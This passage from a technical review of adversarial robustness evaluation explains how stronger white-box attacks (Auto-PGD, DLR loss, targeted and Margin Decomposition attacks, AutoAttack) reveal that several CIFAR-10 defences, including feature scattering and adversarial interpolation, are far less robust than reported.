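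The trained network nevertheless shows signs of imbalanced gradients. As described above, raising the highest wrong logit alone worked better on it than the full margin loss. Its accuracy was about 61% under Ma and colleagues' PGD and 40% under margin decomposition. Ma and colleagues conjecture that stopping at a fixed probability pushes the network towards a particular distribution of outputs, as smoothing does. If the nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.3 equally, the cross-entropy gradient weights the correct logit by 0.3 and each wrong one by 0.033, again a nine-to-one ratio.

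Ma and colleagues found milder cases in two other defences, but attribute neither case to label smoothing. Max-margin adversarial training stops perturbing an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, then pushes the nearest boundary away. They argue that repeating this leaves all the wrong classes about equally distant and the network's outputs for them nearly uniform. The other defence trains the network so that its input gradients resemble natural images, which they think suppresses the gradients of the wrong classes. These explanations are more tentative than the one for label smoothing, which they tested by training matched networks with and without it. They offer no such comparison for the other three methods.

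## How do the stronger white-box attacks work?

Plain PGD uses a fixed step size, maximizes a single loss and starts from random noise. On networks trained with heavily smoothed labels, any of these choices can make it miss adversarial examples within the permitted perturbation limit. The stronger attacks mostly keep PGD's gradient steps within that limit but change the step size, the loss or the starting point.

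### Auto-PGD and the step size

With plain PGD, the attacker has to pick one step size for the whole run. Large steps cover more of the permitted region but overshoot, while small steps raise the loss steadily but may never escape a poor local peak. Croce and Hein tried seven fixed sizes, from a hundredth of the perturbation limit to twice the limit, in runs of 1,000 steps against networks from standard adversarial training and TRADES. With most sizes the loss stopped rising after a few steps, and extremely small steps did no better in the end, so a high step count is weak evidence of a strong attack.

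Their remedy, Auto-PGD, begins with steps of twice the limit and decides during the run when to shrink them. Under the usual limit of 8/255, the first step size is 16/255. A step that large carries a colour value to the edge of its permitted range from anywhere inside it, so plain PGD would only jump between edges. Auto-PGD softens the jumps with momentum. If $u$ is the image that an ordinary PGD step would produce, the next image is

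$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(u - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big).$$

Suppose the last step moved a colour value from 8 below its original level to 8 above, and the gradient now points down. An ordinary step would take it back to 8 below. With momentum, the change is $0.75\times(-16) + 0.25\times16 = -8$, so the value returns to its original level.

At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the first phase is long and later decisions come more often. Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

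1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

The first condition detects overshooting, and the second detects cycles. For example, a loss that repeatedly cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4 rises in three steps out of four, so it does not trigger the first condition. It triggers the second because it never exceeds 4.

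After halving the step size, the attack returns to the highest-loss image it has found and starts the finer search there. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the step size falls from 16 colour levels to 1/16 of a level. The checkpoints scale with the total number of steps, so in a run of 1,000 steps the first decision on whether to halve the step size comes after 220 steps.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack the same number of steps. Auto-PGD lowered accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. Its average advantage over the strongest fixed setting was only about one point with either loss. But the difference can be far larger on a smoothed network, as in Fu and colleagues' test of automatic step sizes.

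A fixed step did better mainly on networks where steps of twice the limit worked best throughout the run. Croce and Hein think the gradients of those networks are so unhelpful that PGD with huge steps succeeds as a kind of informed random search.

### The DLR loss

Changing the loss made more difference on average than changing the step size. One defect of cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the logits. Take four classes with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct, and multiply all of them by ten:

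| | Logits 3, 2, 1, 0 | Logits 30, 20, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.644 | 0.99995 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.440 | 0.000045 |
| Margin loss | −1 | −10 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the logits doesn't change the predicted class of any image, but it shrinks the cross-entropy and its gradient to nearly zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it still works with a small gradient unless the computer rounds it to zero. If the factor is 1,000 instead of ten, the wrong classes have probabilities of $e^{-1000}$ or less. Single-precision arithmetic rounds these to zero, so the gradient is zero too and PGD has no direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD became effective once they divided the logits by a constant.

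They designed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss, to be unaffected by such rescaling:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its closest rival, so DLR is positive only when the network is wrong. For a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0. In the example it is $-(3-2)/(3-1) = -0.5$, and a factor of ten cancels out.

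Vanishing gradients are not the trouble with smoothed networks, whose logits are close together. DLR may help there for another reason, which appears when one works out its gradient. Let $a$ be the correct class's lead over the closest rival and $b$ its lead over the third-ranked class. Then

$$\nabla\mathrm{DLR} = \frac1b\Big[\nabla z_{(2)} - \Big(1-\frac ab\Big)\nabla z_y - \frac ab\,\nabla z_{(3)}\Big].$$

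Label smoothing trains the network to make all the leads equal, so $a/b$ is close to 1 and the correct logit almost drops out. The attack therefore begins by raising the logit of the closest wrong class relative to the next one. This resembles raising the highest wrong logit alone, which Ma and colleagues found to work better than the full margin loss on four such defences. As the gap between the closest wrong class and the other wrong classes grows, $a/b$ falls and the correct logit regains its weight.

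DLR also has a weakness, because an attack can raise it just by lowering the third-largest logit. If the logits change from 3, 2, 1 to 3, 2, 0, the DLR rises from −1/2 to −1/3, although the gap between the top two is unchanged. DLR was still the safer choice in Croce and Hein's comparison. On individual networks, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

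An attacker can also use several losses in one run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) divides the steps of a PGD run between cross-entropy and the margin or DLR loss. Each combination that included cross-entropy beat PGD with any one of its component losses. The average gains were small, at 1.05 points for cross-entropy with the margin loss and 1.39 for cross-entropy with DLR. Among the single losses, the margin loss was the most reliable on average, though cross-entropy beat it on some networks.

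### Trying each wrong class in turn

The margin and DLR losses both push towards whichever wrong class has the highest logit. When several wrong classes have similar logits, their ranking is a poor predictor of which one the attack can reach. Suppose the frog logit for a frog image leads cat by 2.38 and truck by 2.40. The attack pushes towards cat because it ranks higher, but can only reduce that lead to 0.6 within the perturbation limit. Pushing towards truck within the same limit would have caused an error. If cat and truck keep swapping ranks during the run, the attack keeps switching targets, and later steps can undo earlier ones.

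A targeted attack avoids both problems by pushing toward the same wrong class throughout, and the attacker can run it once for every wrong class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call this the MultiTargeted attack and give conditions under which it is guaranteed to find the best perturbation.

If a network's logits are linear in the image near the starting point, the difference $z_t - z_y$ between the target and correct class is also linear, so PGD can reach its global maximum within the perturbation limit. The largest of the nine maxima, one for each wrong class, is the worst case for the image. The ordinary margin loss uses the highest wrong logit at each point, so it can have several local maxima, and PGD may stop at one below the worst case. The MultiTargeted attack ranked first on the public leaderboards for the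 standard and TRADES networks, and it lowered the TRADES network's accuracy to 53.07% on CIFAR-10.

Croce and Hein's targeted DLR loss replaces the closest rival with a chosen class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

The denominator has to change too, because with the old one, the loss for a third-ranked target class would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and have no gradient. With the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0, the new version gives −0.4, −0.8 and −1.2 for the three possible targets.

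The correct logit again nearly cancels when the wrong classes are equal. For a target that ranks below the average of the third and fourth classes, this loss even improves when the correct logit rises. In the example, raising the correct logit from 3 to 4 improves the loss for the last class from −1.2 to −1.14. This can help the attack, because on some of these networks the path to an error passes through a higher correct logit.

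On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was stronger than the untargeted version against 35 of 36 networks. The gain was usually less than 4 points, but it was about 12 points on each of the three networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation or sensible adversarial training. The targeted attack used nine runs of 100 steps and the untargeted attack used five, which may explain part of the gain, but not why it was so much larger on these three networks.

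Targeting alone doesn't make an attack strong. Ma and colleagues also ran a MultiTargeted attack with the margin loss and small fixed steps of 0.8/255, and it left the adversarial interpolation network's accuracy almost 29 points higher than targeted Auto-PGD with DLR did. The two attacks differ in both loss and step size, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

### Output-diversified starts

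Random noise pushes thousands of colour values in unrelated directions, and their effects on the logits tend to cancel. Random restarts therefore begin at different images for which the network gives much the same outputs. Output-diversified initialisation, which Tashiro, Song and Ermon introduced in 2020, randomises the outputs instead. It draws a random weight $w_k$ between −1 and 1 for each class, and takes a few steps of the full size $\epsilon$ to increase the weighted sum of the logits:

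$$x \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \sum_k w_k z_k(x)\Big).$$

PGD then starts from the result, and each restart draws new weights. If the weights are 0.7 for frog, 0.4 for cat and −0.9 for truck, the opening steps raise the frog and cat logits and lower the truck logit, even if the image shows a frog. A random opening makes the network more confident in the right answer about half the time, which plain PGD is never designed to do.

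*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) recorded which random weights led to successful attacks on different defences. On most networks, the opening steps of successful attacks tended to lower the correct logit and raise the logit of the class the network finally predicted. On networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation or max-margin adversarial training, they tended to raise both logits. On a network trained with manifold regularization, they raised the correct logit and lowered the other. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in these cases.

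Liu and colleagues' findings are independent evidence for Ma and colleagues' account of imbalanced gradients, in which the correct logit misdirects the attack. The evidence is independent because Liu and colleagues looked at which starting points succeeded, not at the sizes of gradients.

### Margin Decomposition

Output-diversified starts find the useful opening by chance. Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition attack looks for it deliberately, by splitting the margin loss into its two parts. A run has 100 steps in two stages:

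$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} z_{\max} \;\text{ or }\; -z_y & \text{for the first 20 steps,}\\ z_{\max} - z_y & \text{for the other 80.}\end{cases}$$

In the first stage, restarts alternate between two objectives, raising the highest wrong logit and lowering the correct one, so the attacker needn't know in advance which part of the margin loss is misleading. The second stage uses the full margin loss, since an error depends on both logits. A multi-targeted version replaces $z_{\max}$ with the logit of one chosen class and goes through the classes in turn.

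Within each stage, the step size starts at twice the limit and falls smoothly towards zero. The second stage therefore starts with a step of 16/255, which moves nearly every colour value to an edge of its allowed range, wherever the first stage left it. The first stage helps the second mainly by providing a better gradient for that step. The attack keeps the image with the highest loss from the whole run, even if it came from the first stage.

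Ma and colleagues varied these settings on several defences. The first stage worked best with 20 steps on three of four networks and with 25 on the fourth. Larger opening steps clearly helped. On the adversarial interpolation network, most of the attack's strength came from the first stage. The network misclassified 45.18% of images under the complete attack, 44.53% under the first stage alone, and 43.17% when the two stages were reversed.

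That doesn't show how much of the attack's success comes from its loss and how much from its large steps. A test with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, separates the two better. Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with and without the two-stage loss, using the same number of queries. The two-stage loss raised SPSA's success rate by 17.4 percentage points on feature scattering, 15.5 on adversarial interpolation and 10.9 on sensible adversarial training. Splitting the loss evidently helps even in a very different kind of attack.

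A 40-step attack with momentum was weaker than plain PGD on the same three networks. Ma and colleagues suggest that momentum carries the attack further in a direction that was already wrong.

### LAFEAT and the intermediate layers

All the attacks so far use the network's final logits to choose a direction, but a white-box attacker can also use the intermediate layers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that these layers remain highly vulnerable to perturbation in adversarially trained networks, and introduced an attack targeting them that was about as strong as PGD.

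In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu use these layers to guide an attack on the final output. They leave the defended network unchanged, attach a small classifier to each of its intermediate blocks, and train these classifiers on ordinary training images. Each classifier averages every channel over all positions in the image and computes ten logits from the averages with a single linear layer.

The attack then follows a mixture of two sets of logits. Let $z$ be the final logits and $h$ those of one attached classifier, and let $m_z$ and $m_h$ be the correct class's lead in each. The attack maximizes the cross-entropy of

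$$\beta\,\frac{z}{m_z} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{h}{m_h}.$$

Dividing by the leads puts both sets on the same scale and removes the scale problem that DLR also addresses. Unlike DLR, it lets every class contribute to the loss. The attack must treat the leads as constants when it computes the gradient, because if it differentiated them too, a network with two classes would have a constant loss.

If the attached classifier already gives a wrong answer, the attack ignores it for that step and uses only the final logits. The attack is otherwise similar to Auto-PGD. It has the same momentum and the same initial step size, twice the perturbation limit, but its steps shrink steadily instead of at checkpoints. The attacker tries several values of $\beta$, then targets each wrong class in turn. The second-last block was the most useful to attack in most networks, but in one defence it was the sixth from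 last.

Yu and colleagues first tested the idea by running PGD only on intermediate blocks. Against seven defences, including feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, the resulting images often fooled the complete network too. They conclude that a loss surface can be flat with respect to the image without the intermediate features being flat. A plausible reason the attack works on defences with smoothed labels is that smoothing shapes the final logits directly, whereas the attached classifiers are trained separately on the same features, so their gradients may not mislead the attack in the same way.

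Liu and colleagues object that LAFEAT is impractical because it needs new classifiers for every network and the training data is often unavailable. The first point is correct, but the data is less of an obstacle, since Yu and colleagues found that training the classifiers on the images under attack worked about as well. The extra classifiers can't produce false successes, because an image counts as adversarial only if it fools the original network.

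### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with two existing attacks that search differently. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, has these four components:

| Component | What it does | Budget per image | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Lowers the probability of the correct class | One run of 100 steps | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Pushes one wrong class at a time | 9 targets, 100 steps each | Under 12 points |
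| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes without gradients | One run of 5,000 queries | 70 points |

For each component, the last column gives the largest gap, across the deterministic defences, between a network's accuracy under that component and its accuracy under the strongest component for that network. Every component except targeted DLR missed most of the adversarial examples on at least one network, but at least one component worked well on each network. An image that survives all four components has withstood up to 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries.

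The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but nine of the 99 on CIFAR-100. Croce and Hein left the cross-entropy attack untargeted because it is widely used and worked best against defences that add randomness to the network.

The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It uses the gradients of the correct class's logit and a target class's logit to approximate the boundary between them as flat, then moves the image towards that boundary. The search may leave the permitted region before moving back towards the original image, but the attack succeeds only if the final change is within 8/255. The distance to a flat boundary is the correct class's lead divided by how fast a permitted change can reduce it. Goibert and Dohmatob's argument about label smoothing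 uses the same ratio, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

Ma and colleagues found that FAB's first few steps outside the permitted region also reduced the gradient imbalance on the adversarial interpolation network, although the imbalance rose again as the attack pulled the image back. Untargeted FAB needs the gradients of all the logits at every step, which takes too much computation with 100 or 1,000 classes, whereas targeted FAB needs the boundary with only one class at a time.

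Square Attack is a black-box attack. It changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the network's outputs show that it is closer to an error. The squares get smaller as the search continues. A white-box evaluation can include this attack because an attacker who knows the weights doesn't have to use them, and it is useful where gradients don't help.

Croce and Hein give the example of a defence whose activation function makes the network's output jump abruptly. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR left 32.34% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.44%. A longer Square Attack run, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, left 8.0% on 500 images. On feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, by contrast, Square Attack was far weaker than targeted Auto-PGD. The gradients of these two defences contain useful directions that plain PGD fails to follow.

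Ma and colleagues replaced targeted DLR and Square Attack in AutoAttack with the two versions of Margin Decomposition. Accuracy under the modified ensemble was lower than under AutoAttack on 13 of 17 networks, the same on two and slightly higher on two. The largest reduction was 0.40 points, on feature scattering, and most were below 0.1. Once an ensemble includes targeted attacks with large early steps, the choice between DLR and Margin Decomposition makes little difference to the measured accuracy.

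### Adaptive Auto Attack

AutoAttack runs the same way on every network, and most of its computation goes to images that it never causes the network to misclassify. Liu and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack adapts one part of its procedure to the network and another to the images.

The attack adapts its starting directions to the network. The first restart uses random output weights, as in output-diversified initialisation, and the attack records the weights that led to adversarial examples. Later restarts draw the correct logit's weight between −0.1 and 0.5 if the recorded weights tended to raise that logit, or between −0.5 and 0.1 if they tended to lower it. One other class, chosen at random, gets a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the same record, and the remaining weights stay random.

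The second adaptation is to stop attacking images that are unlikely to be misclassified. Liu and colleagues observed that images surviving 2,000 steps usually have a low margin loss early on. So at each restart, the attack ranks the remaining images by loss and drops those with the lowest. The share it drops grows by ten percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, and then more slowly to 97%. Over the same restarts, the number of steps per restart rises from 25 to 50. Dropped images count as robust, so this shortcut can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it.

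Liu and colleagues tested the first adaptation separately by adding it to margin-loss PGD with 500 steps per image. It lowered accuracy by 14.9 points on feature scattering, but by about one point or less on three other defences. When they reversed the learned directions on the adversarial interpolation network, accuracy was 13 points higher than with random directions. On seven of the other ten networks in that test, the difference was less than half a point. It was larger on feature scattering (2.2 points), sensible adversarial training (3.2) and manifold regularization (14.8).

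With both adaptations, the attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on all of the nearly 50 defended networks that Liu and colleagues tested, by an average of 0.1 points. On most CIFAR-10 networks, it needed less than a tenth as many forward passes as AutoAttack. It needed more than a third as many on the networks trained with feature scattering or adversarial interpolation, because there are many images that an attack can cause these networks to misclassify only after a long search.

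## How far do the reported figures fall under stronger attacks?

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released CIFAR-10 networks for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial training and bilateral adversarial training. Robust accuracy came out 23 to 40 percentage points below the reported figures. For standard adversarial training and TRADES, the difference was only about 3 points. These are the accuracies in percent on all 10,000 test images:

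| Training method | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| TRADES (limit 0.031) | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 | 3.35 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 | 32.25 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.51 | 57.23 | 34.22 | 23.01 |
| Bilateral, R-MOSA-LA-4 | 92.80 | 58.6 | 29.35 | 29.25 |
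| Bilateral, R-MC-LA-4 | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 | 39.97 |

TRADES has a slightly smaller limit than the others, since 0.031 is about 7.9/255. Wang and Zhang call two of their released networks R-MOSA-LA-4 and R-MC-LA-4.

The reported figures come from different attacks. The 60.6% for feature scattering is from margin-loss PGD-100, and the figure for TRADES is from PGD with 1,000 steps. The 66.9% for R-MC-LA-4 and the 47.04% for standard adversarial training are both from PGD-20, the latter measured by the developers of TRADES. Croce and Hein list the other three without naming an attack. The size of the fall depends on which attack produced the reported figure. Feature scattering falls 24 points from 60.6%, 34 from the 70.5% that Zhang and Wang reported under PGD-20, and 22 from the 58.8% that they measured with 1,000 margin-loss steps.

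A fall of 3 points is ordinary. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks under the 8/255 limit and found a median fall of 4 points. Sixteen networks lost less than 6 points, and the other nine, five of which are in the table above, lost more than 11.

The released feature scattering network performs much as reported when the attack resembles the original one. Its clean accuracy is 89.98%, against a reported 90.0%. Under 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD with a step size of 2/255, Croce and Hein measured 66.79%, while Zhang and Wang had reported 68.6%. With the margin loss, Croce and Hein measured 55.30%, against a reported 60.6%. Croce and Hein used five restarts and Zhang and Wang's test script uses one start, which could explain why the newer figures are somewhat lower. The large fall therefore comes from the stronger attack, not from a faulty copy of the network.

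### Which changes to the attack matter most

Croce and Hein also report how each network fared under simpler attacks, which makes it possible to divide the fall into stages. In the next table, each row changes the attack above it, and the accuracies are in percent:

| Attack | Standard | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | Sensible | R-MOSA-LA-4 | R-MC-LA-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
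| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, one run | 44.75 | 64.42 | 71.40 | 56.64 | 59.09 | 69.62 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, five runs | 44.56 | 62.03 | 69.36 | 54.80 | 57.19 | 67.77 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, five runs | 46.03 | 48.96 | 49.40 | 48.41 | 40.33 | 36.58 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR, nine runs | 44.28 | 37.29 | 37.54 | 35.93 | 33.61 | 29.73 |
| AutoAttack | 44.04 | 36.64 | 36.45 | 34.22 | 29.35 | 26.93 |

For feature scattering, running the attack four more times with cross-entropy lowers robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowers it by another 13.1 points, targeting each wrong class by 11.7, and adding the other attacks in the ensemble by only 0.7. For adversarial interpolation, the same four changes lower it by 2.0, 20.0, 11.9 and 1.1 points. Changing the loss function has the largest effect on R-MC-LA-4, where DLR alone lowers robust accuracy by 31 points.

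The full sequence of attacks lowers the accuracy of the network trained with standard adversarial training by only 0.7 points. On this network, DLR is 1.5 points weaker than cross-entropy, but targeting makes up for that. Someone who had tested the stronger attacks only on this network would have had little reason to prefer them.

These shares depend on the order of the changes. They also leave out most of the effect of the step size, because Auto-PGD already starts with large steps. Croce and Hein measured that effect separately by running plain PGD with several fixed step sizes. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts, and the accuracies are in percent:

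| Loss | Step size | Standard | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.8/255 | 44.93 | 67.38 | 71.69 |
| Cross-entropy | 16/255 | 46.46 | 57.31 | 62.52 |
| Margin | 0.8/255 | 45.98 | 55.98 | 67.00 |
| Margin | 16/255 | 47.47 | 48.59 | 57.87 |
| DLR | 0.8/255 | 46.49 | 55.69 | 59.16 |
| DLR | 16/255 | 48.13 | 46.57 | 46.72 |

Larger steps make the attack about 1.5 points weaker on the standard network, but 7 to 10 points stronger on feature scattering and 9 to 12 points stronger on adversarial interpolation. Plain, untargeted PGD with the DLR loss and steps of 16/255 is stronger than Auto-PGD on both defences. It closes about two thirds of the gap between small-step cross-entropy PGD and AutoAttack.

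Even the margin loss that Zhang and Wang used themselves reduces feature scattering's robust accuracy to 48.59%, 12 points below their reported figure. The attack needs only larger steps and restarts.

Changing the attack's starting points also lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues attacked feature scattering with margin-loss PGD, using a total of 100 steps per image divided among four restarts. Switching from random to output-diversified starts lowered accuracy from 54.63% to 42.91%, while keeping random starts and raising the total to 500 steps per image lowered it only to 52.98%.

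Even much more computation achieves little without a better attack. Ma and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 test images with 400 steps and 100 random restarts, up to 40,000 steps per image, and the feature scattering network still had 64.1% accuracy. Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss uses at most 900 steps per image and reduced the network's accuracy to 37.29% on the full test set.

Attacks can produce low figures without the DLR loss or targeting. Untargeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, reduced accuracy to 40.84% on feature scattering, 40.36% on adversarial interpolation and 38.88% on sensible adversarial training. Targeted FAB reduced it to 38.48%, 38.99% and 35.41%, respectively, and was the strongest single attack on sensible adversarial training and on both bilateral networks. Because FAB has a different objective and comes so close to the low figures obtained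 with DLR, those figures are hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of that loss.

Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, reduced accuracy on feature scattering to 59.12%. One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 64.42%, despite full access to the gradients. Square Attack was also stronger on adversarial interpolation (66.88% against 71.40%) and R-MC-LA-4 (66.77% against 69.62%). On the standard network, Auto-PGD was stronger (44.75%, against 53.10% for Square Attack), as one would expect if the gradients are informative.

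### Other strong attacks give nearly the same figures

AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds, so a better attack could lower them further. Ma and colleagues tested most of the same networks with an ensemble built around Margin Decomposition, and Liu and colleagues did so with Adaptive Auto Attack. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training method | AutoAttack | Margin Decomposition ensemble | Adaptive Auto Attack |
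|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.04 | 44.45 | not tested |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 52.51 | 53.01 |
| Feature scattering | 36.64 | 36.25 | 36.31 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 36.45 | 36.55 | 36.21 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 34.22 | 33.84 | 34.00 |

For the three defences in the lower rows, the attacks' results differ by at most 0.4 points. The differences are larger for the two baselines because Ma and colleagues trained their own standard network and attacked TRADES with a perturbation limit of 8/255 instead of 0.031. AutoAttack also left 44.45% accuracy on their standard network. At the larger limit, it left 52.54% on TRADES, about half a point less than at the smaller one.

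The Margin Decomposition ensemble includes two of AutoAttack's four components, so some agreement between their results is expected. Adaptive Auto Attack is a better check because it uses neither of those components. It runs margin-loss PGD from learned starting directions and still produces similar robustness figures. Yu and colleagues describe LAFEAT, their attack through the intermediate layers, as stronger than AutoAttack across the networks they tested.

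Agreement like this makes it less likely that the true figure is much lower, but doesn't rule it out, because attacks that mostly follow gradients could all fail on the same images. The overlap between AutoAttack's components gives a rough idea of how many more images another attack might fool. On the standard network, the full ensemble fooled 24 more images than its best single component. The difference was 65 images on feature scattering, 109 on adversarial interpolation and 119 on sensible adversarial training. On the bilateral networks, it was 184 for R-MOSA-LA-4 and 217 for R-MC-LA-4. When different attacks succeed on different images, a further attack will probably succeed on some more, so the bilateral figures are likely to overstate robustness the most.

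### Why results for the same attack disagree

The papers disagree far more about weak attacks than about strong ones. For feature scattering under PGD, Ma and colleagues report 69.35% and Liu and colleagues report 54.63%. Both attacked the released network under the same perturbation limit, but with different versions of PGD. Ma and colleagues maximized cross-entropy, using 100 steps with a fixed size of 0.8/255 and five restarts. Liu and colleagues maximized the margin loss, using 25 steps that shrank from 8/255 towards zero and four restarts.

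The choice of loss accounts for most of the 15-point difference. In Croce and Hein's tests with steps of 0.8/255, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered accuracy by 11 points, from 67.38% to 55.98%. Their 67.38% is still 2 points below the other paper's 69.35%, although both papers describe the same loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts. Neither paper explains this gap.

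Ma and colleagues also ran a margin-loss attack, which they label CW. Feature scattering kept 69.56% accuracy under this attack, 9 points more than the 60.6% in Zhang and Wang's own paper. The attack was probably weak in general. It left the standard network with 51.49% accuracy, compared with 45.32% under cross-entropy PGD. It left JARN-AT1, a defence that makes input gradients resemble natural images, with 50.15%, compared with 19.36% under PGD. In Croce and Hein's tests, the two losses differed by only about a point on standard adversarial training. The 69.56% is therefore poor evidence that the margin loss doesn't help against feature scattering.

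The most surprising result is that Ma and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack left adversarial interpolation with 66.30% accuracy, almost 29 points more than targeted Auto-PGD with DLR did. Croce and Hein measured 67.00% using the same margin loss as MultiTargeted, with small steps but no targets, so targeting lowered accuracy by less than a point.

In their table of step sizes, larger steps alone lower accuracy from 67.00% by 9.1 points, and DLR alone lowers it by 7.8. Both together lower it by 20.3, more than the sum of the two. An attack on this network evidently needs both a suitable loss and large steps, and targeting doesn't help much without them. Against feature scattering, targeting helped even with small steps. The MultiTargeted attack left 43.37% accuracy, 12.6 points less than untargeted PGD with the same loss and step size. Neither paper explains why targeting with small steps works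 on one network and fails on the other, even though the defences are so similar.

For bilateral adversarial training, the papers tested different networks. Ma and colleagues chose R-MOSA-LA-8, which they call the strongest one released. Its accuracy was 36.61% under AutoAttack and 36.48% under their own ensemble. Croce and Hein's 29.35% is for R-MOSA-LA-4. The number at the end of each name appears to be the perturbation limit during training, which would be 8/255 for R-MOSA-LA-8 and 4/255 for R-MOSA-LA-4.

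R-MOSA-LA-8 and R-MOSA-LA-4 have nearly the same accuracy under small-step PGD with cross-entropy, at 61.20% and 61.92%. Under AutoAttack, the network trained under the larger limit is 7 points ahead. Wang and Zhang had found the opposite, that training under the smaller limit gave higher robust accuracy. A weak attack can therefore mislead researchers about which version of their own method to prefer, as well as about how robust it is.

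### Methods and datasets that these tests leave out

Croce and Hein, Ma et al., and Liu et al. give no results for Adversarial Vertex Mixup or interpolated adversarial training. Neither method is on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which ranks 99 networks by their lowest known robust accuracy, usually the AutoAttack figure.

The lowest CIFAR-10 robust accuracies in Lee and colleagues' main results are 53.6% for Adversarial Vertex Mixup and 69.5% for its combination with feature scattering. Both come from margin-loss PGD, which overstated the accuracy of feature scattering by more than 20 points. The combination shares feature scattering's training attack and soft labels, which is good reason to expect its accuracy to fall a lot under stronger attacks, but the size of the fall is unknown.

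There is also little evidence for other datasets. Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-100 networks and Liu and colleagues compared twelve, but none used the defences discussed here. Croce and Hein included no SVHN networks, and Ma and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that Zhang and Wang released a trained network only for CIFAR-10.

Lee and colleagues retrained feature scattering networks on both datasets but attacked them only with PGD, so their results don't fill this gap. We also can't infer the size of the fall on the other datasets from the 24-point fall on CIFAR-10, because the number of classes and the difficulty of the task both affect how many adversarial examples an attack can miss.

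### The new ranking

The stronger attack reverses the order of the methods. These are the positions of six networks among the 25 that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit:

| Training method | Rank by reported accuracy | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 1 | 17 |
| Bilateral, R-MC-LA-4 | 2 | 22 |
| Feature scattering | 4 | 16 |
| Bilateral, R-MOSA-LA-4 | 5 | 21 |
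| Sensible adversarial training | 8 | 19 |
| Standard adversarial training | 17 | 10 |

All five newer networks had higher reported accuracy than standard adversarial training but lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The most accurate network under AutoAttack was trained with additional unlabelled images. It reached 59.53%, only 3 points below its reported figure.

The order is the same on RobustBench, where many later methods now rank above all of them. TRADES is 67th, standard adversarial training 79th, feature scattering 88th, adversarial interpolation 89th and sensible adversarial training 91st. R-MOSA-LA-4 is 93rd, and R-MC-LA-4 isn't listed. RobustBench still gives 36.64% as the best known robust accuracy for feature scattering, although Ma and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found slightly lower values.

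Low training compute no longer distinguishes feature scattering either. *Fast is better than free*, which also trains with a one-step attack, has 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is 6.6 points higher than feature scattering, with a much smaller network, though its clean accuracy is almost 7 points lower.

### What is left of the robustness

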